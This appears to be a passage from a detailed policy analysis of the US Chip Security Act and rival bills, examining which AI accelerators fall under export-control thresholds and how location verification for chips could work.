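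Counting only the highest result can produce surprising figures. AMD's MI355X performs about 5,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, for a TPP of about 40,000. At 6 bits it performs about 10,000 trillion, the same as at 4 bits, which gives a TPP of about 60,000. This doesn't change whether the MI355X is covered, but a much smaller chip with the same design could cross a threshold because of its 6-bit speed.

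Some companies do not publish the area of their dies, but this figure is usually not needed to tell whether a data-centre chip with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 is covered. Such a chip avoids 3A090.b only if its density is below 1.6, which even at a TPP of 2,400 would require more than 1,500 mm² of silicon. Current lithography machines can print a die of at most about 858 mm². A data-centre processor made from a single die is therefore covered if its TPP is 2,400 or more, and this includes Google's TPU v5e and Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100 Pro.

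Die area determines whether a chip with a total processing performance between 1,600 and 2,400 is covered. Nvidia's L4 is slower than Tenstorrent's Wormhole, but its die is only about 294 mm², so its performance density is high enough to fall under 3A090.a. Wormhole uses an older manufacturing process and has a die of about 670 mm², so its performance density is just under the 3.2 limit.

A small maker's chip could also be treated as covered by default. A foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a unless someone rebuts the presumption. A start-up that is not an approved or authorised designer, and whose chip has more than 30 billion transistors, might be unable to rebut it when the foundry ships its chips. The bill does not specify whether a presumed classification counts as "classified under" 3A090, though the foundry would probably assume it does.

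For gaming and workstation cards, the practical limit is a TPP of 4,800. The bill would cover Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card and RTX PRO 6000 workstation card, which are above that limit, but not the RTX 5080 or RTX PRO 5000. AMD's Radeon gaming cards are all well below it. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots, is also below the limit, with a TPP of about 4,140.

A successor to the RTX 5080 that was a third faster would cross the threshold. Nvidia warned investors in August 2026 that export controls may affect it more as gaming chips improve. It also reported that the French competition authority is questioning whether gaming and data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) are separate product categories. That competition inquiry doesn't bind BIS, but the exclusion in 3A090 depends on the same distinction. If Nvidia began marketing the RTX PRO 5000 for servers, its TPP of 4,128 and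 density of about 5.5 would put it in 3A090.b without any change to the chip.

### Chips that cloud companies make for themselves

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all design AI chips for their own data centres, and each has at least one that meets 3A090.a. Meta's second-generation MTIA is the least obvious case. Its TPP is only 2,832, but its 421 mm² die is small enough to put its performance density above the 5.92 threshold. The first MTIA had a TPP of about 800 and would be outside the bill.

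The requirement applies to chips that meet the definition only when they are exported, reexported or transferred in-country. None of these requires a sale, so a company that ships chips to its own building abroad is exporting them.

Suppose that TSMC makes a batch of TPUs in Taiwan for Google, and that US rules apply to them:

- If they go to a Google data centre in Oregon, the bill requires nothing.
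- If they go straight to a Google data centre in Finland, that is a reexport, and they need location verification first.
- If Google later moves the Oregon chips to Ireland, that is an export, and they need it then.
- If Google moves chips between two of its buildings in Ireland, nothing happens under the bill as long as the end user and end use stay the same.

Renting the chips to a customer abroad over the cloud would not trigger the bill on its own, since that access doesn't count as an export, reexport or transfer.

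In practice, a company with data centres around the world would probably put the mechanism in all its chips. When it orders them, it may not know which country each will end up in, and it would want to be able to move them later.

These chips also carry a different smuggling risk, which the bill makes no allowance for. A typical Nvidia chip may pass through a server builder, a distributor and a reseller, as Tavenner describes, and could be diverted at each sale. A TPU that goes from the packaging plant to Google's own data centre has fewer chances to be diverted.

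If Google designed a chip, owns it and runs the data centre, a verification system operated by the chip designer would have Google checking its own chips. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers for remote checks, to avoid conflicts of interest. That seems more important for in-house chips than for chips with an outside buyer.

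### Chips designed to stay below the thresholds

Nvidia answered the October 2023 thresholds with a set of data-centre chips for China. Each of them stops just short of a different limit:

- The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 in 3A090.b.1.
- The L20 has a TPP of about 1,910 on a die of about 609 mm², for a density of 3.1, just under the 3.2 in 3A090.b.2.
- The L2 has a TPP of about 1,540, just under the 1,600 below which density is irrelevant.

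The gaming cards follow the same pattern. The RTX 4090D, a version of the RTX 4090 for China, uses a modified, slower chip to meet the export limits, according to PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China*. Its TPP is about 4,700, and its successor, the RTX 5090D, has a TPP of 4,750.

The Chip Security Act doesn't cover these chips because they are outside 3A090. The sponsors wanted to stop the smuggling of chips that the government restricts, but the government also restricts some chips that are not in 3A090.

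On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, according to Nvidia (2025). AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors dated April 15, describes "a new license requirement" for exporting its MI308 to China and other arms-embargoed countries, and to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent there. AMD warned of charges of up to about $800 million.

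BIS can impose a licence requirement like this on particular exports by notifying a company directly, often by letter, without amending the control list. Neither company's disclosure mentions a new classification, and the thresholds in 3A090 have stayed the same.

The arithmetic confirms that the H20 is outside 3A090. The evidence for the MI308 is indirect. If 3A090 had covered it, AMD would already have needed a licence to sell it to China, and the April 2025 licence requirement would not have been new. Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes $800M haircut as US gov't cuts off China's AI GPU* also describes both chips as designed to meet the earlier restrictions.

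The notice to Nvidia used a different test from 3A090. As Nvidia described it in its May 2026 quarterly report, the notice covered the H20 and any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a processor can read its memory, and it often limits how fast a trained AI model can produce answers. The H20 can read 4 terabytes per second, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. The standard H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, even though the H20 has less than a sixth of its TPP.

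BIS has since added memory bandwidth to its licensing policy too, with a January 2026 rule that allows case-by-case review only for chips with a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. But 3A090.a and .b still don't include a bandwidth threshold, so the bill omits one too. The only memory test in 3A090 is in paragraph c, which applies to loose memory stacks. A stack on its way to be built into an H20 could therefore be covered even though the finished H20 would not be.

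The bill requires location verification for H200s that Nvidia ships to a customer in China under a licence, but not for H20s shipped the same way. If a company in Malaysia buys H20s and resells them to China without the required licence, the chips would have no mechanism to detect it, even though this is exactly the sort of diversion the sponsors described. The duty to report diversion would not apply either, because it covers only the products that require location verification.

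BIS could partly fill this gap itself. Nvidia has told investors in its reports that the government might make chip tracking a condition of a licence. That could work for H20s going to China, but not for those going to countries where no licence is required.

The bill hurt the H20 even though it would not have applied to it. After American legislators proposed mandatory features for chips, the Chinese government publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities, a suspicion that came largely from the bill. Nvidia denied that the chip had such vulnerabilities and said the government's questions had discouraged customers.

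This gap was large when Cotton introduced the bill. In the quarter that ended on April 27, 2025, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s, so one chip outside the definition brought in about a tenth of its $44.1 billion revenue. The gap has since become much smaller. The United States granted some H20 licences from August 2025, but Nvidia reported a year later that Chinese restrictions had left it unable to sell the H20s it had in stock. Any chip maker can still design a new chip that falls below the thresholds, and the bill would not cover it until BIS changed 3A090.

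### How much of the market the definition covers

Chipmakers do not report sales by ECCN, so there is no exact figure for the share of sales covered. That share must be very high for Nvidia's data-centre business, because its major products all fall under 3A090.a, with the chips for China as the main exceptions. In August 2026, Nvidia described itself as effectively shut out of China's data-centre market, even after some licensed H200 shipments. Those H200s are also covered, and they made up less than 1% of its latest quarterly data-centre revenue.

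Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter that ended in July 2026. That total includes gaming and other products, and it is not a market share, but it gives an idea of how much hardware is involved. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) describes the market for advanced accelerators as led by a small number of US chip designers. The table lists those designers' main products.

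The covered share also depends on whether one counts units sold or computing power. Most gaming cards are below the 4,800 limit, so the definition probably covers a minority of graphics processors sold. The share of computing power covered is much higher because the definition covers the fastest products. One B200, for example, has about 15 times the TPP of an H20.

Recent smuggling cases suggest that the definition covers the right products. In October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of a California server business, who is charged with routing more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. The servers contained A100s, H100s, RTX 4090s and RTX 5090s, according to Rajaraman and colleagues. All four fall under 3A090.a. The RTX models are gaming cards, and their presence in the servers makes it harder to dismiss their coverage as a drafting accident.

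### Which chips can already answer a location check

A remote location check needs a chip that can prove its identity, through what is usually called attestation. Otherwise a smuggler could leave a different machine at the approved site to respond in its place.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's GPUs, explains how the company's system works. Each GPU has a unique secret key fused into its hardware. The chip uses the key to sign a certificate, the first in a chain of five that leads back to Nvidia. The verifier checks the chain against its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate, so that a tampered driver can't supply a fake root certificate. It also checks with an Nvidia service whether any certificate has been revoked. It then compares the identifiers of the chip's software with Nvidia's reference records.

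This identifies the chip, and the timing test locates it. A signal in optical fibre takes about a millisecond to cover 100 km and return, so if the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 500 km away. A longer delay is harder to interpret, because it could come from distance or from a slow network.

The Nvidia chips in the table are not equally ready for location verification. Avellar and Grunewald report that a basic version has worked on the H100, and that Nvidia's own location software will reportedly appear first on Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200. *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*, a news report, quotes an Nvidia official as saying that Blackwell has better security features for attestation than the two previous generations, Hopper and Ampere, and that the company was studying options for those. The H100 and H200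 are Hopper chips, and the A100 is an Ampere chip. The A100 is probably the hardest of the covered data-centre products to make compliant, since Nvidia introduced its full GPU confidential-computing system with Hopper.

Compliance would be harder for gaming cards. According to *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), Nvidia's attestation relies on protected hardware in its data-centre products and is not available to someone who rents a consumer Blackwell card without administrator rights. The RTX 5090, a consumer Blackwell card, is in the same paragraph of 3A090 as the B200 but lacks the B200's ready-made means of compliance.

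There is less evidence about AMD's accelerators than about Nvidia's. Avellar and Grunewald name AMD as another maker that could deploy the necessary firmware, but the prototype and the planned software they describe are both for Nvidia chips. Whoever makes the chip, the proof of identity has to come from the accelerator itself, because proof from the server's central processor isn't much use if someone has removed the accelerators and sold them.

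There is also little public information about attestation on the in-house chips from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Because these companies control the hardware, the software and the data centers, they could add a location check without asking customers to install anything. The difficulty would be convincing BIS to trust the results.

Cost matters more for small makers. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware for remote checks would cost under $1 million, and a network of trusted servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. That expense would be negligible for Nvidia but could be significant for a company like Tenstorrent, which would have the same obligation for its Blackhole cards. A shared network run by a third party, as CSET proposes, would reduce the cost, but each maker would still need to put a secure key in its chips and write the software.

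This difference between makers may help explain a public disagreement over whether the bill is workable. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies including Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the House bill, recalled in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine. The two statements could both be accurate, because Nvidia has working software for its newest chips, while other members of the association may have nothing comparable.

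Even Nvidia's software would need changes before a regulator could rely on it. TechInformed reports that it is an optional service that customers install themselves. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that an operator who controls such software can disable or remove it. They propose building a 5G radio into the chip's package instead, so that the check bypasses the operator's computer and network. They have tested this only in simulation, and because it would require new hardware, it wouldn't help with any product in the table. They designed it for data centres and business sites, and explicitly not for gaming cards in people's homes.

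A maker without attestation could still comply if Commerce accepted another method. The bill allows physical mechanisms, and CSET considers physical inspection the only feasible alternative to timing checks. Inspection is more practical for some products than others. Cerebras sells large systems with one enormous processor each, so an inspector could count a customer's entire stock in an afternoon. AMD's accelerators are installed by the thousand in data centres, where inspectors could check a sample of serial numbers. Neither method is realistic for an RTX 5090 in someone's home.

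## July to December 2025: a data-centre limit and other bills' definitions

The sponsors first changed the bill's coverage in a full replacement text drafted July 15, 2025. The draft kept the four control numbers but would have let the Commerce Department exclude gaming cards. Bill Huizenga, the House sponsor, then turned it into a proposed amendment, dated August 29, to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026. In the same months, members of Congress proposed two other chip bills whose definitions cover the H20, which the Chip Security Act does not cover.

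### "Marketed for artificial intelligence datacenter use"

The U.S. Congress draft of July 15 adds a paragraph to the definition of a covered product. The paragraph authorises the Commerce Secretary to modify the definition so that only products "marketed for artificial intelligence datacenter use" are subject to the bill. The draft ends with a list of things the bill does not direct the Secretary to do, which includes requiring chip security mechanisms for exports of products not marketed for that use.

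Neither provision removes gaming cards automatically. The Secretary could choose not to modify the definition, and the list at the end relieves Commerce of a duty but does not forbid it to act. An RTX 4090 would have stayed a covered product until Commerce removed it. Until then, a company licensed to export the card would still have had to report any diversion of it, because the list mentions only chip security mechanisms, not the duty to report.

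The list also mentions only exports. Shipping a gaming card from a factory in Taiwan to a shop in Germany is a reexport if US rules apply to the card. Read literally, the draft still required Commerce to mandate location verification for it. This was probably an oversight, and Commerce could have fixed it by modifying the definition.

The existing exclusion in 3A090 covers chips "not designed or marketed" for data centres, but only up to a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. The July draft has no TPP limit, so Commerce could have exempted the RTX 5090, which has a TPP of 6,704, and any faster gaming card released later.

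The draft also drops the word "designed", which matters for the chips that cloud companies make for themselves. Meta designed its MTIA chip for AI data centres but doesn't sell it. The draft doesn't define "marketed" or specify whose marketing counts. If the word means offered to customers, the MTIA isn't marketed, and Commerce would not have had to require location verification when Meta exported it. Google's TPUs are a clearer case for coverage because Google advertises them to its cloud customers.

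For some products, coverage would depend on how the maker packages the same chip. Nvidia sells the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell in a workstation edition and a server edition, and only the server edition is plainly marketed for data centres. Servers also count as products themselves. If a company fills a server with RTX 4090s and advertises it for AI data centres, the server is a 4A090 product that meets the marketing test, even if the cards sold separately don't. The bill would therefore have remained relevant to smuggling cases like the one from October 2026, in which the servers allegedly contained RTX 4090s and 5090s. It would not have helped if a smuggler bought the cards separately and assembled the servers in China.

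Loose high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would probably have stayed covered. The new wording extends to "components", and the memory makers advertise HBM for AI accelerators.

### Who asked for the limit

No public source names a company or group that asked for this wording. CSIS connects it only loosely to "mounting industry concerns", and reports that Nvidia, AMD and Intel had neither openly opposed the bill nor endorsed it. The bill's supporters maintained that they had always meant data-centre chips. If so, the press coverage of gaming cards in May gave them a reason to clarify.

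CSIS says the draft "explicitly excludes" consumer hardware. That doesn't match the bill as introduced, and it only partly matches the July draft, which lets Commerce exclude gaming cards but doesn't exclude them itself. A gamer or graphics-card maker could not have been sure how Commerce would use that power. CSIS also describes a prohibition on features that could disable a chip. The July draft has no such prohibition and only lists kill switches among the things it does not direct Commerce to require. CSIS may have been working from this draft or a similar one, but if so it overstated both provisions.

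### Other changes to who is bound

The July draft also moved the burden towards chip designers. It did not direct Commerce to apply the requirements to a company that fabricates covered products, unless that company also designs them. TSMC would therefore have had no obligations as a manufacturer. The exception would not have covered SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron for their memory, because they design the memory they make.

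Products no longer had to be "outfitted with" a mechanism, only "secured by" one, and the list of acceptable mechanisms became much longer. It included:

- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's approved site;
- periodic certifications by a US-headquartered company that all its covered products are accounted for, if Commerce finds that the company keeps them under continuous and secure control;
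- timing tests against a trusted server, using software or firmware;
- other methods that Commerce finds can verify location "with significant confidence".

The draft also doubled the time that Commerce would have to impose the requirement, from 180 days to a year.

These changes make broad coverage more workable. The owner of an old A100 that cannot respond to a timing test could use an audit instead. Google, Amazon and Microsoft could certify the location of their own chips, which is convenient for them but relies on owners to report accurately. Neither option would work for a gaming card in somebody's home, which is a practical argument for the data-centre limit, apart from any privacy objection.

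### The August amendment

Huizenga's version for the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), kept the same four control numbers and phrase about AI data centres. It let the Secretary modify the definition "from time to time", which makes clear that Commerce could revise the limit more than once. It didn't require Commerce to consult the public first.

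The amendment also separated "successor" from "substantially similar" control numbers, which the original bill had grouped together. It added "any successor" number to each pair of control numbers and covered products under "substantially similar" numbers in a separate clause. This supports the broader reading of the May bill, in which "substantially similar" includes the unlisted .z paragraphs such as 5A992.z.

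The amendment was visibly unfinished. Some cross-references still followed the July draft's numbering, and the enforcement section contained a bracketed question about what record exporters were supposed to help maintain. The amendment also kept the July draft's clauses on competition from foreign chips.

Members could offer only those amendments to the House defence bill that the House Rules Committee had selected. The committee's *House Report 119-255* (2025), dated September 9, lists two amendments led by Huizenga, one on NATO members' defence spending and the other on China's efforts to build or buy foreign ports. The House passed the bill without voting on his chip amendment.

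The final defence act became law on December 18, 2025, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 3838 (119th) Congressional Activities*. The Chip Security Act remained a separate bill, and Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* reports that it was still awaiting action by the full House in March 2026.

### The GAIN AI Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act

The GAIN AI Act would give American customers priority in buying AI chips. Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed it on September 2, 2025, as an amendment to the Senate's version of the defence bill. A company applying for a licence to sell advanced chips to China, or another country under a US arms embargo, would have to certify that it had given US buyers at least 15 business days to ask for them and that it had no backlog of US orders. Commerce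 would have to refuse any application without the certification.

The proposal got further than Huizenga's amendment. The Senate included it in the defence bill it passed in October, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Nvidia objected, saying it never deprives American customers to serve the rest of the world, according to Shilov's *Nvidia says we never deprive American customers*. The White House also opposed the proposal. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported in November that David Sacks, the administration's AI adviser, was leading an effort to remove it from the defence bill. Negotiators had left it out by December 3, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025). Banks argued in a July 2026 statement that the January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China adopted the act's core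 principles (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

Supporters had also introduced the GAIN AI Act as a standalone bill in both chambers. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* dates the Senate bill to early November and the House bill to a week before.

The AI OVERWATCH Act, H.R. 6875, would give Congress a say over chip sales to adversaries. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it on December 18, the day the defence act became law. In the committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025), he compared this role to Congress's existing oversight of arms sales.

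The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) would require a licence for covered chips going to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, or to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those countries. Commerce would have to send each application to Congress at least 30 days before approving it, giving Congress time to pass a resolution blocking the sale. The bill would also cancel those customers' existing licences and prohibit new ones until two weeks after the administration gives Congress a national security strategy on chip exports.

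Neither act requires location verification. Under the AI OVERWATCH Act, Commerce would have to certify that a sale has "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" to keep the buyer from supporting a hostile country's military or intelligence services. Location checks might be one of these mechanisms but would not be enough, since they show only where a chip is. Both acts exempt "trusted" US companies from certain licence requirements outside the countries of concern if those companies meet security standards against diversion. Commerce would write the standards and could choose whether to include location checks.

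The Chip Security Act, in its various versions, appears to be the only chip bill Congress considered in 2025 with a location-verification requirement. The other two bills are relevant here because they also define AI chips, but do so differently.

### Control numbers or thresholds

The Chip Security Act names Export Control Classification Numbers (ECCNs) and relies on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to describe the chips. The alternative is to write the technical limits into the statute. The GAIN AI amendment of September 2, as the U.S. Congress printed it, did this. It covered any chip that met at least one of these tests:

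- a TPP of 2,400 or more and a performance density of 1.6 or more;
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 3.2 or more;
- memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, interconnect bandwidth of at least 1,100, or a total of at least 1,700 for the two together.

The TPP and density tests come from 3A090 and together cover nearly everything in its paragraphs a and b. They don't cover a chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 and a density below 1.6, but such a chip would need more than 3,000 mm² of silicon. The bandwidth test goes beyond 3A090 and uses the same kinds of measurement as the notice the government sent Nvidia about the H20 in April 2025.

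The September text had no exception for consumer products. It cited 3A090 to define "integrated circuit" but probably did not bring in that entry's exclusion, so it covered far more gaming cards than the Chip Security Act. The RTX 5080, AMD's Radeon RX 9070 XT and even Intel's Arc B580, with a TPP of 1,864, all meet the thresholds in 3A090 and are left out of it only because of the exclusion.

This affected countries besides China, because the amendment also required a licence for covered chips going to any country outside three BIS lists of mostly friendly countries. But the priority for US buyers applied only to sales to countries under an arms embargo and to countries hosting, or planning to host, an embargoed country's military or intelligence facilities.

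The separate GAIN AI bill changed the definition a good deal. The U.S. Congress text covers:

- products classified under 3A090, 4A090 "or related" ECCNs;
- products that are "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to those;
- chips that meet the September thresholds or have a TPP of at least 4,800 at any density.

A product needs to fit only one of these descriptions. The bill excludes anything "not designed or marketed for data centers", whatever its speed. Meta's MTIA would still be covered because that wording keeps "designed". The certification about US buyers would not apply to products that a company designs and makes exclusively for its own use, so the bill addresses in-house chips explicitly rather than relying on the meaning of "marketed".

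The AI OVERWATCH Act uses almost the same definition but names 5A002.z as an example of a product "substantially similar" to those in 3A090 and 4A090. This gives some further support for reading the same phrase in the Chip Security Act to include encryption products, though a later bill by a different sponsor is weak evidence of what the May drafters meant.

A third bill from December, the SAFE Chips Act, also combined ECCNs with thresholds, according to 3DTested's *Senators lobby for SAFE Chips Act*. By that account, the bill's exception for gaming hardware excluded products already listed under 3A090 or 4A090, so the RTX 4090 would still have been covered.

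### Three chips under each definition

The H200, the H20 and the RTX 4090 show where the definitions differ. In the table, "covered" means that a chip meets a bill's definition. Covered chips would be subject to location verification under the Chip Security Act and to licensing conditions under the other bills.

| Definition | H200 | H20 | RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act, May 2025 | covered | not covered | covered |
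| Chip Security Act, July and August drafts | covered | not covered | covered unless Commerce removes it |
| GAIN AI Act, September amendment | covered | covered | covered |
| GAIN AI Act, separate bill | covered | covered | not covered |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, as introduced | covered | covered | not covered |

The H200 is covered every time, because its TPP is far above every limit that anyone proposed.

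The H20 is covered only by definitions that include a memory bandwidth limit, because it stays just below the TPP and density limits in all five. Its memory bandwidth is 4,000 gigabytes per second, nearly three times the limit of 1,400 in the GAIN AI and AI OVERWATCH bills. The new paragraph in the July draft of the Chip Security Act would not have covered the H20, because it lets Commerce narrow the definition to make sure that "only" data-centre products are covered, but not widen it.

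The L20, another chip that Nvidia designed for China, is also just below the density limit, but its memory bandwidth is only 864 gigabytes per second. It falls outside all the numerical tests, so it would be covered only if Commerce or a court found it "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to a listed chip.

The RTX 4090, by contrast, easily meets the performance limits, so the result depends on how each bill treats consumer products. As with the July draft, building the card into a server can also change the result. The GAIN AI and AI OVERWATCH exclusions apply to products that are not designed or marketed for data centres, but a rack server full of RTX 4090s usually is designed or marketed for them.

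The two sponsors of the Chip Security Act also co-sponsored bills whose definitions cover the H20. Cotton co-sponsored the GAIN AI bill, and Huizenga co-sponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act. However, neither the July draft nor the August amendment added a bandwidth test to the Chip Security Act.

### How well each method lasts

A definition based only on ECCNs covers more or fewer chips whenever BIS amends 3A090. If a bill sets its own thresholds, BIS cannot remove chips above them from the bill's coverage by changing that entry. For example, if BIS raised its limits until 3A090 no longer covered the H200, the GAIN AI and AI OVERWATCH bills still would, because the chip's TPP is above 4,800.

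Those bills cover a chip that meets either the ECCN test or the thresholds, so BIS could still widen their coverage immediately by amending 3A090. The main weakness of using thresholds alone is that chipmakers can design around them. BIS needed a year to respond to Nvidia's A800 and H800, and Congress would probably need longer. The combined definition lets BIS respond to new designs without letting it relax the statute's thresholds.

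Under the separate GAIN AI bill, BIS could still get around this by changing the formula instead of the limit, because the bill takes the meanings of TPP and performance density from 3A090 without fixing a date. Nvidia's L4, for example, has a TPP of 1,940 on a die of about 294 mm², for a density of 6.6. If BIS also counted other silicon in the package, and the total area exceeded about 606 mm², the density would fall below 3.2 and the L4 would no longer meet the thresholds. The AI OVERWATCH Act prevents this by using the formulas as they stood on December 15, 2025.

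The drawback is that the limits stay fixed while chips get faster. The B200's TPP is 15 times the 2,400 threshold, and the TPP of Nvidia's Rubin is about 58 times the threshold. In a few years, even the slowest AI accelerators on sale may exceed it, so a limit meant for the most advanced chips would gradually come to cover nearly all AI chips. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected in 2025 that the act would apply to older AI processors. Supporters of strict controls might not mind, since old chips can still be useful in large numbers.

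The bandwidth test is likely to become outdated first because it has no minimum TPP. The RTX 5090 has a memory bandwidth of 1,792 gigabytes per second and is excluded only because it is a consumer product. That exclusion doesn't apply to server processors such as AMD's Venice (a code name), announced in June 2025 with a memory bandwidth of 1,600 gigabytes per second. Venice is a general-purpose processor rather than an AI accelerator, but on a plain reading it would be an "advanced integrated circuit" under the GAIN AI Act. The bills also don't define "interconnect bandwidth". Manufacturers often add up the traffic in both directions, which doubles the figure, so two companies could report different bandwidths for the same connection.

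Both bills allow updates, but only after a long delay. Under the GAIN AI bill, Commerce could add technical parameters from three years after enactment, following public comment. It could not remove any, so only Congress could have taken server processors out. The AI OVERWATCH Act allows parameters to be modified as well as added, starting 18 months after the administration delivers its national security strategy. Changes would need a majority vote of the Operating Committee for Export Policy, which includes several government departments. A June 2026 amendment by the bill's sponsor, Mast, moved the date for the formulas to January 1, 2026, and added a separate class of "restricted" chips (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

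Outdated thresholds would do more harm in the Chip Security Act than in these two bills, because the Act applies to shipments to every foreign country. The GAIN AI certification and the AI OVERWATCH licence rules affect sales to a short list of countries, where many legislators would accept restricting some chips unnecessarily. If the Chip Security Act had copied the bandwidth test unchanged, makers of ordinary server processors might have had to provide location verification for customers in Germany and Japan.

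Relying on ECCNs is therefore a reasonable choice for a worldwide requirement, even though it leaves out the H20. As a narrower fix, the drafters could have kept the four control numbers and added data-centre chips that exceed a bandwidth limit and meet a minimum TPP high enough to exclude general-purpose processors. A minimum of 2,000, for example, would have covered the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368, without depending on BIS to change 3A090.

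## March to June 2026: the committee version and the revised list

On March 26, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 to send the Chip Security Act to the full House as a standalone bill, with a substitute that replaced the entire text as introduced. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote that afternoon, but Congress Docket's *Various Measures* (2026), a copy of the markup record, lists a recorded vote, and Huizenga's *UNANIMOUS* also gives the count as 42–0.

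The vote came a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Bill Huizenga, the House sponsor, credited the Trump administration with technical assistance and industry with feedback. Most of the known changes since the May 2025 version make the bill easier to comply with.

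### What the committee text requires

The committee text keeps the one-year deadline from the July 2025 draft but changes what a mechanism has to show. Under the main provision, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether a product has been "illegally diverted to destinations of concern". A test that could rule out China would pass, even if it couldn't tell whether the chip was in Malaysia or Thailand.

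The committee also weakened the second stage of the bill, in which Commerce studies stronger mechanisms and can then make them mandatory. Rehman points out that the study is now due two years after enactment instead of one, and that Commerce "may" act on it, rather than "shall" as in the May 2025 bill. Commerce would then have up to two more years to act, so stronger mechanisms might not be mandatory until four years after enactment.

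Huizenga loosened the text again in June, when he offered it as an amendment to the House version of the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The committee text requires mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable". Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, dated June 28, requires them only to the extent that they fit the recommendations Commerce sends Congress 210 days after enactment. Commerce would therefore largely decide how strong its own mandate is. The committee text also requires the final rule to make companies report when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is where it should be, while under the June amendment the rule "may" do so.

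### The June 2026 list

The June amendment defines a "covered integrated circuit product" as "a certain integrated circuit, computer, or other product" classified under 3A090, 4A090, 5A002.z or "related .z" control numbers. The definition also includes "other functionally equivalent or substantially similar items". The table compares it with the definition in the May 2025 text from the U.S. Congress.

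| Product | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips and loose high-bandwidth memory (3A090) | named | named |
| Computers and assemblies with AI chips (4A090) | named | named |
| 3A001.z, 4A003.z | named | "related .z" |
| 4A004.z, 4A005.z | only if "substantially similar" | "related .z" |
| Encryption hardware under 5A002.z | only if "substantially similar" | named |
| Encryption hardware under 5A004.z, 5A992.z | only if "substantially similar" | "related .z" |
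| Software under 5D002.z, 5D992.z | not covered | unclear |
| Entries that BIS renumbers | "successor" numbers | only as similar items |
| Similar chips outside the listed numbers | not covered | unclear |
| Products not designed or marketed for data centres | covered if under a listed number | excluded |
| Central processors and network switch chips | covered if under a listed number | excluded |

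The new list settles the main uncertainty in the old one by clearly covering AI servers that their makers classify under 5A002.z or 5A992.z because the servers encrypt data. All the .z paragraphs use the performance limits of 3A090 or 4A090, so it is hard to see how any of them could be unrelated.

Coverage of software is less certain. A program under 5D002.z might count as an "other product", but another clause directs the Commerce Secretary to limit coverage to chips, computers, electronic assemblies and components, so Commerce would probably leave software out. It also isn't clear what verifying a program's location would mean.

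The word "certain" is a smaller problem. Read literally, it suggests that only some products under these control numbers are covered, but the amendment identifies them only through its exclusions, so the word probably adds nothing.

Loose high-bandwidth memory (HBM) remains covered because none of the exclusions mentions memory. In more than a year, the sponsors have not said that they didn't mean to cover it.

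### Whether similar items include the H20

The May 2025 bill extended coverage to similar control numbers. The June text refers to similar items, which might bring in Nvidia's H20.

The factual case for covering the H20 is fairly good, because its fast memory lets it do much of an H100's work in running trained models. If "functionally equivalent" describes what a product does, the H20 is an obvious candidate.

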